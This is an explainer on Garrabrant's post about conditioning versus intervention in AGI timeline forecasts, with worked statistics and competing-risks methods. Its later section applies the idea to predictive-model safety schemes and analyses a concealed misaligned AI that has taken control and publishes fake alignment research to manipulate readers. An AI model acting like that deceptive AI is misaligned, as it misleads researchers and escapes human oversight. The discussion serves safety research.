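# Garrabrant's "Don't Condition on no Catastrophes" and safety schemes built on predictive AI

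## What the 2018 post argues

Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the short post *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* on the forum LessWrong on 21 February 2018. It is about a question that people interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do more or less any intellectual work a person can, often ask one another: by what date do you think there is a 50% chance of AGI, "conditioned on no other form of civilizational collapse happening first"? Garrabrant wrote that the post's purpose was to make readers cringe at that question.

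Forecasters are often asked when AGI will arrive if no catastrophe comes first, where a catastrophe is a collapse of civilization that prevents AGI and has some cause other than AGI. The condition has a sensible motive. A forecaster who expects a nuclear war may doubt that AGI will ever arrive, and the person asking usually wants to hear about AI research instead. Garrabrant objects that the risk of war still affects the answer. The absence of an earlier catastrophe is evidence that AGI came sooner, so a forecaster who takes the condition literally will give an earlier date than one who simply ignores war.

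### Conditioning and intervention

The objection rests on an everyday distinction. Suppose traffic is light on half of all mornings, and a bus arrives on time on 90% of the light mornings and 30% of the heavy ones. A commuter hears that today's bus was on time. In 100 mornings, the bus is on time on 45 light ones and 15 heavy ones, so the chance that traffic was light today rises from 50% to 75%. She now also expects that a colleague who takes a taxi down the same road got in on time. She has conditioned on the bus being on time, which means she keeps only the possible worlds in which that is true and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one. This changes her beliefs about both the effects of the bus being on time (its passengers are at their desks) and the causes (the traffic).

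Suppose instead that a police escort had brought the bus in on time regardless of traffic. The passengers are still at their desks, but the chance of light traffic stays at 50%, and the commuter has learned nothing about her colleague's taxi. This is an intervention, written do(bus on time). She supposes that something is set from outside, so she changes her beliefs about its effects but not about its causes.

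Garrabrant thinks most people who hear the condition "given that no war comes first" silently replace it with "suppose wars were not a thing," which sounds similar but is much closer to an intervention.

### The Alice example

Garrabrant invents a forecaster called Alice to show how far apart the answers can be. If she ignored every other kind of collapse, she would think AGI equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years. If she ignored AGI, she would expect an extinction-level nuclear war within the same 100 years, also equally likely at any time. She isn't worried about any other catastrophe. These two hypothetical dates are independent, but in the actual world, whichever event happens first prevents the other.

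With war ignored, Alice's median date for AGI is 50 years away. Each possible world can be treated as a pair of dates, one on which AGI is due and one on which war is due. Conditioning on no war before AGI keeps only the worlds in which AGI is due first. The chance that war is due later than AGI is 90% if AGI is due in year 10 and 10% if it is due in year 90. Worlds with AGI due in year 10 are therefore kept nine times as often as those with AGI due in year 90, though Alice thought them equally likely to begin with. In Garrabrant's terms, the condition favours AGI dates early enough to stop a war that would otherwise have come.

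The exact distribution takes a few lines. For AGI to come first and yet not have come by year a, both dates must lie in the remaining 100 − a years, which has probability (1 − a/100)², and AGI must be the earlier of the two, which by symmetry has probability one half. Dividing by the overall chance that AGI comes first, also one half, gives

P(AGI has not come by year a, given that it comes first) = (1 − a/100)².

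This falls to one half at a = 100 × (1 − 1/√2), or about 29.3 years.

The post mistakenly gives Alice's conditional median as 33 years. The median of this distribution is 29.3 years, and its mean is 33.3. If anything, the correction strengthens the argument, because the gap between the answers to the two questions grows from 17 years to almost 21.

Alice's chance that AGI has arrived by a given year, under three versions of the question, is as follows.

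| Years from now | War ignored | Given that AGI comes first | No clause at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 9.5% |
| 25 | 25% | 44% | 22% |
| 50 | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |
| 75 | 75% | 94% | 47% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The last column shows what Alice actually expects to happen. War prevents AGI in half of her worlds, so her probability of AGI reaches 50% only at the end of the century. The same beliefs give a median of 100, 50 or 29 years, depending on the clause.

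Most of the trouble comes from conditioning on AGI arriving before a war. An early AGI leaves less time for a war to happen first, so learning that no war comes before AGI shifts Alice's estimate toward earlier AGI. Her estimate would shift by exactly the amounts above even if AGI had no power to prevent a war. In that case, learning that no war comes in the next thirty years would not change her estimate at all, because the dates of war and AGI would be independent.

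### Why set war aside

Garrabrant thinks the conditional question is less useful to discuss, though he does not claim that it lacks an answer. He writes that setting catastrophe aside makes it easier to take in another person's model of how AGI might arrive and to "double crux", which means looking with someone who disagrees for a point that would change both people's minds. He also offers a sampling procedure to replace conditioning, and this procedure gives Alice's 50 years.

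The problem is clearer with a second forecaster, Bob, who shares all of Alice's views about AI research but thinks nuclear war is impossible. Asked the conditional question, Bob answers 50 years and Alice answers 29. They seem to be two decades apart on AI, though they disagree only about war. Worse, Alice would seem to expect AGI sooner if she became more afraid of war. If she compressed her war dates into the next 50 years, her conditional median for AGI would drop to 14.6 years.

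The first commenter on the post worries that a poll using the conditional wording averages answers to two different questions. Some people leave other disasters out of their estimate unprompted, because disasters don't come to mind. Others, whom the commenter calls pedants, adjust for them as the wording requires.

Another commenter raises a different objection to what they call catastrophe-censoring. Suppose someone expects the first human to set foot on another planet in 50 years if all goes well, but sees some chance of a setback such as a pandemic or an economic disaster. As the setback gets worse, with everything else fixed, the forecast date moves later, as it should. But once the setback is bad enough to count as a catastrophe, conditioning on no catastrophe excludes every world that contains it, and the date jumps back towards 50 years. The commenter grants that a more realistic range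 of setbacks would produce a complicated curve that eventually turns downward, not one sudden drop, but considers this the same problem.

It illustrates well how odd the conditional question is, but it is also a problem for Garrabrant's preferred question. Someone told to imagine that catastrophes were "magically not a thing" would also go back to answering 50 years once the setback was bad enough to count as a catastrophe. The jump comes from excluding a category of events with a blurry boundary, whether by conditioning or by imagining them away. Only conditioning also pulls the answer towards early dates, as in the Alice example.

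A third commenter doubts that the dates are independent. The commenter argues that climate change contributed to drought and civil war in Syria, and that the war drew in the United States, Russia and Iran, which raised the risk of a nuclear exchange. The commenter adds that military conflict also speeds up computing, as with the early computer ENIAC, which was used for artillery tables and nuclear weapon simulations. The same tensions could therefore bring both war and AGI closer. The commenter cringes at both questions but has no better one to offer.

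Shared causes make the conditional answer harder to interpret. If no war came first, that suggests calmer politics, and so perhaps less military funding for AI and a later AGI date. This works against the effect in Alice's case, and the net effect could go either way. An intervention at least has a definite meaning here (leave the tensions as they are and remove only the war), although it is hard to imagine a world of severe tension in which war cannot break out.

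### How surveys word the assumption

Large expert surveys have handled the problem in several ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Before answering, respondents read an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The instruction doesn't use "first" or "given that", and it most naturally reads as telling respondents to set the risk of disruption aside, which is what Garrabrant wanted.

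AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), an account of the previous round, describes the forecast of 36.6 years as "conditional on" undisrupted science, which is less precise than the wording of the survey question. Most readers will take the two wordings to mean the same thing, but for a respondent like Alice "conditional on" would refer to a different quantity.

The 2023 survey also includes a rough, unplanned test of the clause. A separate group of respondents, who got no instruction about disruption, forecast the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The aggregate forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance only by 2116, though the two milestones are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues suggest that the missing clause may be one reason,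 since respondents may have expected major disruption to science. They also point out that the second group first considered particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and that people may have read "occupations" as involving more physical work or as requiring actual adoption of the machines. Because the questions differed in several ways, the 69-year gap doesn't show how much the clause matters. Even a comparison that varied only the clause wouldn't show which way respondents had read it, because both readings lead to an earlier date than having no clause.

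By 2026 at least one large panel had moved to an explicitly conditional format. In April and May of that year, experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it happened at all. The median expert put the chance at 80%. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

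The second answer is conditioning in the strict sense. It excludes every world in which AGI fails to appear this century, whether because of a war or because the problem proved too hard, and AGI tends to arrive earlier in the worlds that remain. Unlike the format Garrabrant attacked, this one includes a first answer that shows how much probability the condition excluded. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median somewhere between those years. This is rough, because a product of two medians need not match any single expert's view. Alice would answer 50% and 29 years in the same format, and nobody would mistake her for an optimist. But readers couldn't work out her 50-year figure, the date with war set aside, from those two answers.

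One commenter under the post favoured rewording the question but thought this would probably not shift survey results much, because most respondents already set catastrophe aside, if they think about it at all. That is plausible, and it fits Garrabrant's own guess about how most people hear the question. But forecasts of this kind are very sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues got a 50% date for high-level machine intelligence 34 years away when they fixed the years and asked for probabilities, but 17 years away when they fixed the probabilities and asked for years. The two questions are logically equivalent, so the commenter seems a little overconfident.

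### Reception

The post drew modest attention. Garrabrant entered it and three other posts for the AI Alignment Prize in the comments under Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano's *Announcement AI Alignment Prize winners and next round* (2018). He ranked it second of the four for the importance of its insight, and was surprised by the difference from readers' votes, which had placed it third. One reader, who had voted only for the other three, explained that it is often useful to make vague talk about timelines more precise, but that Garrabrant had not shown that his preferred question was the one to ask. The judges accepted all four posts as a single entry. In April, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) awarded Garrabrant the second prize of $4,000 for a group of posts that included this one, and described each as "a small but noticeable step forward".

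The post is only about questions that people ask human forecasters. Garrabrant doesn't discuss predictive AI, meaning systems that output predictions of what will be observed, or how to question it. He mentions in passing that his alternative to conditioning resembles "causal counterfactuals", and at least one reader remembered the post for that more general idea. In a November 2019 comment on evhub's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explained what he meant by "imputing" a worldview. He compared it to a move in a causal Bayes net, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects: one supposes that an event happened, leaves its causes unchanged, and reasons forward about its effects. He linked to Garrabrant's post, which he remembered as a good one on this idea, but then noticed that it never uses the word "impute" and began to worry that he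 had made the term up.

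## The resampling procedure and what it recovers

Garrabrant replaces conditioning with a procedure for building a new distribution over futures. Alice, the forecaster in his example, draws a future at random from those she thinks possible. If it ends with AGI, she records the date AGI arrives. If it ends with a nuclear war in year t, she draws another, but only from futures in which neither AGI nor a catastrophe has happened before year t. If that one also ends in a catastrophe, she changes t to the new date and draws again, until she gets a future that ends with AGI and records that date. After repeating the whole procedure enough times, she can take the median of the recorded dates.

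Suppose Alice's first draw has a war in year 30. She replaces it with a future that reached year 30 without a war or AGI, and this one has a war in year 45. The next replacement must have reached year 45 without either, and it has AGI in year 80, so she records 80. Someone conditioning on no war before AGI would also throw out the first future, but would draw the replacement from all futures, including those with AGI in year 5. According to *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes*, the only difference between the two methods is that resampling requires the replacement to have reached the date of the discarded future's war without a war or AGI.

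### Why Alice gets 50 years

The hazard of an event is the chance that it happens in the next short interval, given that nothing has happened yet. Alice thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive on any date in the next 100 years, so if it has not arrived by year s, its hazard is 1/(100 − s) per year. That is 1% a year now, 2% in year 50 and 10% in year 90. The possibility of war doesn't change these figures because the two dates are independent, so Alice learns nothing about when AGI will arrive from the absence of war up to year s.

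The procedure preserves this hazard. In any year s, the future that Alice is following is one in which nothing has happened so far, either because her original draw has lasted that long or because she required it of the replacement. The chance of AGI in the next short interval is therefore the same as if war were impossible. Multiplying together the chances of getting through each interval without AGI gives

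P(AGI has not come by year a) = exp(−∫₀ᵃ ds/(100 − s)) = 1 − a/100,

which is one half at a = 50.

As long as neither AGI nor war has happened, Alice gives them equal chances of coming first. Excluding the futures in which war comes first therefore doubles the chance of AGI in the next interval. This raises the hazard to 2/(100 − s) and lowers her median to 29.3 years.

Counting the futures also gives a median of 50 years to AGI under resampling. By year 50, AGI has come first in 37.5% of futures, war has come first in 37.5%, and neither has happened in 25%. Resampling keeps the futures where AGI came first and redraws those that ended in war. A third of the redrawn futures reach AGI by year 50, which adds 12.5 percentage points and brings the total with AGI to 50%.

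### Competing risks

Garrabrant asked readers to suggest a name for his procedure. Medical statisticians have long worked on the same problem under the name "competing risks". In *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) define a competing event as one that makes the event of interest impossible. A man who dies of heart disease can no longer die of prostate cancer. They distinguish the risk "under elimination of competing events", meaning the risk if an intervention had prevented all other deaths, from the risk without such an intervention. For AGI by year 50, Alice's figure is 50% with competing events eliminated and 37.5% without that intervention. The 75% she gets by conditioning is the 37.5% rescaled so that the risk eventually reaches 100%.

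To estimate the risk under elimination, statisticians can treat a death from another cause as censoring, as if the patient had dropped out of the study. They then know only that the patient had not died of prostate cancer by that date. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard tool for such data, uses the patients still under observation to estimate the chance of getting through each date on which someone died, then multiplies those chances together.

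In *The Two Sample Problem with Censored Data* (1967), Efron showed that another construction, now called "redistribute to the right", gives the same answer. Every patient starts with equal weight. The statistician takes the earliest censored patient, divides that patient's weight equally among everyone with a later date, then does the same for each later censored patient in turn. The table applies this to five simulated futures, with war as the censoring event.

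| Future ends with | Starting weight | After sharing out the war in year 30 | After sharing out the war in year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in year 15 | 3/15 | 3/15 | 3/15 |
| War in year 30 | 3/15 | 0 | 0 |
| AGI in year 45 | 3/15 | 4/15 | 4/15 |
| War in year 60 | 3/15 | 4/15 | 0 |
| AGI in year 90 | 3/15 | 4/15 | 8/15 |

With these weights, the mean time to AGI is 63 years. Conditioning would drop the two futures with wars and weight the other three equally, giving a mean of 50 years.

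Garrabrant's procedure does the same thing with random draws. Taylor, Murray and Hsu describe an even closer match, "risk set imputation", in *Survival estimation and testing via multiple imputation* (2002). They replace each censored date with the date of a patient drawn at random from those still at risk after it. If the new date is also censored, they leave it censored, whereas Garrabrant draws again. They then apply the Kaplan-Meier estimator to the filled-in data, and prove that averaging over many such data sets reproduces the Kaplan-Meier estimate from the original data.

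One commenter on the post suggested weighting each future by "the inverse of the probability of nuclear war before the time of AI" and then rescaling. The commenter probably left out a "no", because the method works if the weight is the inverse of the probability of *no* war before AGI. For Alice's futures with AGI due in year 10 and in year 90, the correct weights are 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, which cancel the nine-to-one advantage of the earlier date and restore her uniform distribution. The weights as the commenter wrote them would be 1/0.1 and 1/0.9, which would increase that advantage to 81 to one. They also grow without limit as the AGI date approaches the present, so they would add up to infinity and Alice couldn't rescale them.

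Statisticians call the corrected version inverse probability of censoring weighting. Strawderman and Baer (2023), in *On the Role of Volterra Integral Equations*, show that it agrees with the Kaplan-Meier estimator and with Efron's construction, apart from complications when the last observation is censored. In the table, the future with AGI in year 90 has to escape two wars, the first striking one of four remaining futures and the second striking one of two. Its chance of escaping both is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. Dividing 1/5 by 3/8 gives the 8/15 in the last column.

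### The comparison with Solomonoff induction

Garrabrant also compares his procedure to deriving Solomonoff induction from the "universal semimeasure". Solomonoff induction is an idealized method for predicting a sequence of symbols. It considers every computer program that could have printed the sequence so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts the next symbol from what those programs would print. But some programs halt or get stuck in a loop, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than one. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) explain in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that the remainder is the chance that the sequence ends. Garrabrant likens the end of the sequence to a war.

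Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe two ways to remove this remainder. Solomonoff's method rescales at every step so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to one. The other method removes all programs that print only finitely many symbols and rescales once, which amounts to conditioning on the sequence never ending. Suppose a sequence is equally likely to begin with 0 or 1. A sequence that begins with 0 never ends, while one that begins with 1 has an even chance of stopping later. Rescaling at every step leaves the probability of an initial 1 at one half. Conditioning on an endless sequence lowers it to one third, because sequences that begin with 1 and later stop are excluded.

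*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) explains that the single rescaling is equivalent to drawing many sequences and discarding those shorter than some length n. The paper mentions the disadvantage that the probability of a short opening then depends on n. Alice's conditional forecast has a similar defect, since conditioning raises her probability of AGI within ten years from 10% to 19%, almost entirely because it excludes futures with wars after those ten years.

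The comparison is imperfect because Garrabrant's replacement future can have a completely different history, as long as it has reached year t without AGI or a catastrophe. Solomonoff's rescaling keeps all the symbols printed so far and changes only the probabilities of what comes next.

### When AGI and war share causes

This difference matters if the same conditions affect both AGI and war. One commenter pointed out that Garrabrant's procedure gives Alice the distribution she had before she added war to her model. But the commenter found it unclear what the procedure would measure if Alice thought technological progress or politics influenced both dates.

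A hypothetical forecaster, Carol, thinks the world is equally likely to be fast or slow. In fast worlds, AGI is due in year 20, but there is a 60% chance of a war in year 10, perhaps because an arms race drives both. In slow worlds, AGI is due in year 60, with a 20% chance of a war in year 40. If an intervention removed the wars and changed nothing else, Carol's mean AGI date would be year 40.

Conditioning on no war before AGI keeps 40% of the fast worlds and 80% of the slow ones. The slow worlds now have two thirds of the probability, and the mean rises to 46.7 years. Conditioning made Alice's estimate of when AGI arrives too early, but it makes Carol's too late, because peace is evidence that she lives in a slow world.

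Resampling moves the date even further. When Carol draws a fast world with a war in year 10, she replaces it with a world that gets past year 10. All the slow worlds get past it, but only 40% of the fast ones do, so the replacement is slow five times out of seven. When she draws a slow world with a war in year 40, she always replaces it with another slow world. In the end 2/7 of her worlds are fast and 5/7 are slow, which gives a mean of 48.6 years.

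| Method | Fast worlds | Slow worlds | Mean AGI date |
|---|---|---|---|
| War removed by intervention | 50% | 50% | 40 |
| Conditioning | 33% | 67% | 46.7 |
| Resampling | 29% | 71% | 48.6 |

Conditioning distorts Carol's answer in two opposite ways. It gives slow worlds more weight because they are more peaceful in year 10, but less weight because they may have a war later, before AGI arrives. Resampling corrects only the second distortion, which had partly offset the first, so its answer is further from 40 than the one conditioning gives.

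Resampling can give the wrong answer because it uses only Carol's probabilities for which event happens first and when. Suppose another forecaster, Dan, thinks the dates of war and AGI are independent. He gives war a 30% chance in year 10 and, if it does not come then, a 20% chance in year 40. He gives AGI a 2/7 chance of being due in year 20 and otherwise expects it in year 60. Dan and Carol agree on the probability of every outcome that anyone could observe: a 30% chance of war in year 10, 20% of AGI in year 20, 10% of war in year 40 and 40% of AGI in year 60. With war removed, Dan's mean time to AGI is 48.6 years and Carol's is 40, but resampling gives 48.6 for both.

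Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that someone like Dan always exists. Whatever the probabilities of each cause of death at each age, some model with independent causes fits them perfectly, so no amount of data on which event came first, and when, is enough to tell whether the causes are related. In his example with two related causes of death, 37% of individuals would survive the first cause for ten units of time if the second were removed. For one of the strengths of relationship he used, an otherwise correct calculation that assumed independence would give 14%.

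*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which data on other characteristics of the individuals overcome Tsiatis's result. Young and colleagues use weights that depend on each patient's measured history, which work if that history includes every relevant cause that the two events share. Carol could do the same by replacing fast worlds only with fast ones and slow worlds only with slow ones, which would give her 40 years. But this works only because some fast worlds escape the war. If all of them had a war in year 10, she would have no fast world to draw.

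### Asking the question directly

The commenter who raised the problem of shared causes thought it simpler to ask Alice directly for her AGI forecast with everything else "removed" from her model. This seems to work better for human forecasters than the resampling procedure. Carol knows what she thinks would happen in a fast world without a war, so she can answer 40 while Dan answers 48.6. The direct question also works for someone certain that a war will come before AGI, who could follow Garrabrant's procedure forever without drawing a future that ends in AGI.

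The weakness of the direct question is that "removed" is ambiguous. Young and colleagues point out that their method requires a well-defined intervention, which is a particular problem when the intervention is an unspecified way of eliminating all other causes of death. Carol has the same difficulty. Her answer is 40 years if war is avoided by luck, but 50 if a treaty prevents it by ending the arms race and this turns half of the fast worlds into slow ones. Whoever asks the question therefore needs to specify how war is avoided, for example by telling her to assume that international tensions develop as she expects but never lead to war.

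Resampling doesn't require this choice, because it uses only futures that the forecaster already considers possible. It also has a definite meaning when causes are shared. It combines, year by year, the chance of AGI in worlds where nothing has happened yet. But the figure of 48.6 would mislead someone who wants to understand Carol's views on AI research, since part of it comes from her views on which worlds are peaceful.

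## What a predictive AI infers from a good outcome

Garrabrant wrote about questions that people ask other people, but a user can also ask a conditional question of a predictive model, an AI that takes some observations as given and predicts what else would be observed with them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes using large language models this way. A language model learns to predict how a text continues, so when given the title of a research paper, it predicts the paper. Users would supply titles, dates and other context that lead the model to predict the most useful work people could do. The main example is research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

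Safety schemes built on predictive AI are appealing because a model that only predicts has no plans of its own. If it predicts a careful researcher, its output should be about as safe to read as that researcher's work. Hubinger and colleagues consider this approach the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. They are less sure that real models only predict, especially after the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

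They tried the idea on a version of GPT-3.5, a now-obsolete OpenAI model. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution, a fair prediction of what such a paper would contain. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. But they couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or a prediction of a paper that merely claims to have one.

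### Inferring causes from observations

To predict what else is true given an observation, a model has to infer what probably produced it. Hubinger and colleagues call this "back inference". In one of their examples, if someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday. The inference also depends on what the model already knows. Suppose a model sees a report that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. If it knows little about him, it might infer that he went home to his family, but if it knows he grew up in the Bay Area, it needs another explanation and might infer an earthquake.

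The user can condition only on what the model's data sources would show. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of condition an observation conditional, and they compare the data sources to cameras. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turns events into internet text and then into training data. A user can condition on an image of a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond actually being there, because a thief could have put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera.

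### Four possible futures

Suppose a user wants research from a world in which AI went well, and conditions the model on a historical record that shows no AI catastrophe. (Here, unlike in Garrabrant's post, AI causes the catastrophe.) Before seeing the record, the model considers four futures possible:

- AI is safe (30%).
- War or collapse prevents advanced AI (10%).
- A misaligned AI, one with goals its makers didn't intend, takes control and conceals this (5%).
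- AI causes a catastrophe that everyone can see (55%).

Only the visible catastrophe, the most likely disaster, would appear in the record, so conditioning removes it and rescales the remaining 45%. Safe AI rises to 67%, war or collapse to 22%, and concealed control to 11%. The combined share of the two remaining bad worlds more than doubles, from 15% to 33%. Research from this record has an 11% chance of coming from a world that a hidden AI controls.

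If the user could condition on neither kind of AI catastrophe having happened, this would also rule out the concealed AI, leaving safe AI at 75% and war or collapse at 25%. Intervening on the record wouldn't help, because supposing that someone forges a clean record doesn't change any of the probabilities, including the 55% for a visible catastrophe.

Alice's estimated date for AGI changed because she conditioned on which of two events came first. This example, by contrast, involves several hidden causes that could each produce the same record. In both cases, someone tries to set a bad outcome aside but instead changes the probabilities of whatever might explain its absence. Garrabrant's distinction between conditioning and intervention applies to both.

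### Asking for something too good

A clean record does not favour a concealed AI over a safe one, because both would produce it. Conditioning on a more ambitious outcome can favour the concealed AI. Hubinger and colleagues consider conditioning on a full solution to alignment appearing one year from now. People are very unlikely to solve alignment that soon, so the model may predict a "solution" written by a deceptive AI to manipulate its readers.

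To extend the example, suppose such a solution appears within a year in one in 50 worlds with safe AI and one in 1,000 worlds with war or collapse. Suppose also that any concealed AI is already at work and always publishes a fake solution.

| World | Before any condition | Record shows no AI catastrophe | Record also shows a solution within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI | 30% | 67% | 11% |
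| War or collapse | 10% | 22% | 0.2% |
| Concealed misaligned AI | 5% | 11% | 89% |
| Visible AI catastrophe | 55% | 0% | 0% |

The last column depends heavily on assuming that a concealed AI would publish fake research. If only one in ten did, the concealed AI's share would be 45%. The motive is the most speculative part of the argument. Lucassen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, suggest that an AI already in control might publish a fake in case its world is only a prediction. People in the real world might then read the fake research and build an AI from it. Hubinger and colleagues respond that it is enough for some malign AIs to care about this, as long as the model's predictions reflect that.

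The model can produce something dangerous even if it isn't superintelligent and its training data contains no writing by a superintelligent AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, even though the researcher is only human.

The problem also has a simpler version that doesn't involve deception. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would most likely have been exceptional humans, but in 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a machine. As AI improves at research, excellent research likewise becomes evidence of an AI author. A user who asks for better work than people would normally produce is then increasingly likely to get a prediction of what an AI would write, and that AI may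 not be safe.

As early evidence, Hubinger and colleagues report a test in which another GPT-3.5 model wrote a short article about the future of AI. Asked who had written it, the model answered "an AI writer" when the question came after the article and "Sophia" when it came before. This is weak evidence even about that model, because OpenAI's fine-tuning may have made it more inclined to call itself an AI, and Hubinger and colleagues later couldn't reproduce their samples.

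*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about aligned AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The experiment tested the models' own behavior, so it doesn't show who a model would think wrote an implausibly good paper. But it suggests that a model's expectations about AI, which supply the 5% in the example, come partly from its training text.

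A hidden AI is only one explanation for an unlikely document. The model might infer that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" is an April Fools' joke, or that the whole document is a prompt someone wrote for a language model, in which case it might continue the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues expect these mistakes to make a model less useful but not catastrophic. They worry more that the model could infer from an unlikely observation that its data come from a simulation, because whoever ran the simulation could then influence its predictions.

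### Is it safe only if the world was already safe?

Hubinger and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own proposal. Predicting a future is probably safe if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist in it, but if they are likely to exist, the model may well be predicting their output. The method would then work only where the outcome would have been good anyway, and would not reduce the overall risk.

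Their reply uses a calculation by Lucassen and colleagues. Let n be the probability the model gives, before any condition, to a world with no manipulative AI. Let c be the chance that a plan for solving alignment succeeds in such a world. A manipulative AI, if there is one, anticipates the condition and always makes the plan appear to succeed. Conditioning on success then gives

P(no manipulative AI, given that the plan appears to succeed) = nc / (nc + 1 − n).

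The alternative is to carry out the plan in reality, which works with probability c. The calculation assumes that the real world contains no manipulative AI, because otherwise the situation is already lost. Conditioning is better when n is greater than 1/(2 − c), which is just over one half for a plan with little chance of success.

Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of working. If the model assigns a 5% probability to a manipulative AI, conditioning on the plan's success yields genuine research about 66% of the time, far better than 10%. If that probability is 50%, the figure drops to 9%, slightly worse than relying on the plan's original 10% chance. The people in the predicted world only need to write the research down, not put it into practice, so the user can ask about plans that would be terrible to carry out.

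There is still a limit to how much the user can ask for. If the probability of a manipulative AI is 5% and some other strategy has a 20% chance of success, conditioning on anything less likely than about 1.3% is worse than using the other strategy. Lucassen and colleagues advise staying well above that threshold, because getting close to it would require extraordinary confidence in the forecasts.

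The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that the AI always knows what the user will ask for. One commenter on the post suggests picking the condition at random from several that would serve equally well, so that the AI has to guess. Another replies with an example of four mutually exclusive events, each with a natural chance of one in eight. A manipulative AI that guesses correctly a quarter of the time makes the chosen event twice as likely, so conditioning on that event doubles the odds that the AI is manipulative. Conditioning on the weaker statement that one of the four happens also doubles those odds, so randomizing gains nothing over it. The first commenter accepts this, though the second still wants a more rigorous proof before giving up on the idea.

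In another respect the calculation is optimistic, because it counts every prediction from a world without a manipulative AI as a success. Researchers in such a world could still agree on a wrong solution.

Even so, the reply seems to meet the objection for predictions about the near future. The objection is about whether misaligned AIs will ever exist, whereas n is only about the period the model is predicting. Someone who expects AI to go badly within twenty years can still be confident that no hidden AI is at work today, and could gain a lot by conditioning on a short stretch of unusually good research. Over a longer period, a manipulative AI might arise within the predicted world, which Lucassen and colleagues treat as a separate risk.

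Lucassen and colleagues thought in 2022 that the risk of a manipulative prediction was very low. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that by the time anyone builds a predictor this powerful, it could assign quite a high probability to a hidden superintelligence. The method may therefore be safest while predictors are still too weak to make it useful.

### Agents that assume a high score

Experiments with simple agents show a related mistake, in which the hidden cause is luck rather than a concealed AI. Developers train a model on recorded episodes to predict an agent's next action from its situation and eventual score. They then tell the model to assume a high score, and the agent takes whatever action the model predicts. These agents are called return-conditioned, after "return", the technical term for the total score.

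Suppose an agent can choose a gamble that scores 10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, or a safe option that always scores 5. Only the gamble can score 10, so an agent that assumes it will score 10 always gambles. Its average score is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. The agent has correctly inferred which action precedes a score of 10, but that action still loses 90% of the time.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) tested this with a similar game in *You Can't Count on Luck*. One action always gave a reward of 1, while two others gave random rewards that were negative on average. They trained a return-conditioned agent on 100,000 steps of random play. Even with the best choice of target score, the agent averaged −0.02, whereas always choosing the safe action would have scored 1.

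They also tried a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the player wins by making a 128 tile. The return-conditioned agent won 57% of the time. Increasing its training data from 5% of the recorded play to all 5 million steps didn't help, because more data only makes the agent better at predicting which moves were made in winning games, when it needs to know which moves make winning most likely.

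Paster and colleagues then had the agent assume a high average score for a group of episodes instead of a high score in one episode. They grouped the episodes so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help to predict the random events in it. This agent scored a perfect 1 in the gambling game and won 81% of the time at 2048. In simulated movement tasks without randomness, the two methods performed about equally well. This fits a 2022 proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, summarized in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), that return conditioning finds the best policy only under strong assumptions, including that chance plays almost no part.

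Conditioning on success isn't always harmful. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that if "success" matches the real objective, imitating the actions that led to success can't make an agent worse on average. But the improvement may be tiny. An agent that chooses equally often between options with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5% would raise its overall rate only from 50% to 50.005% by imitating its successful choices.

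Scores can serve as a suitable measure of success if they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and each is treated as a probability of success. In the example above, the safe option succeeds 75% of the time and the gamble 10%. An agent that at first chooses each option half the time, and then conditions on success, will choose the safe option 88% of the time, which raises its average score from −1.5 to about 3.5. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that under fairly broad conditions, repeating this step leads to the best policy among the actions the agent tried at the start.

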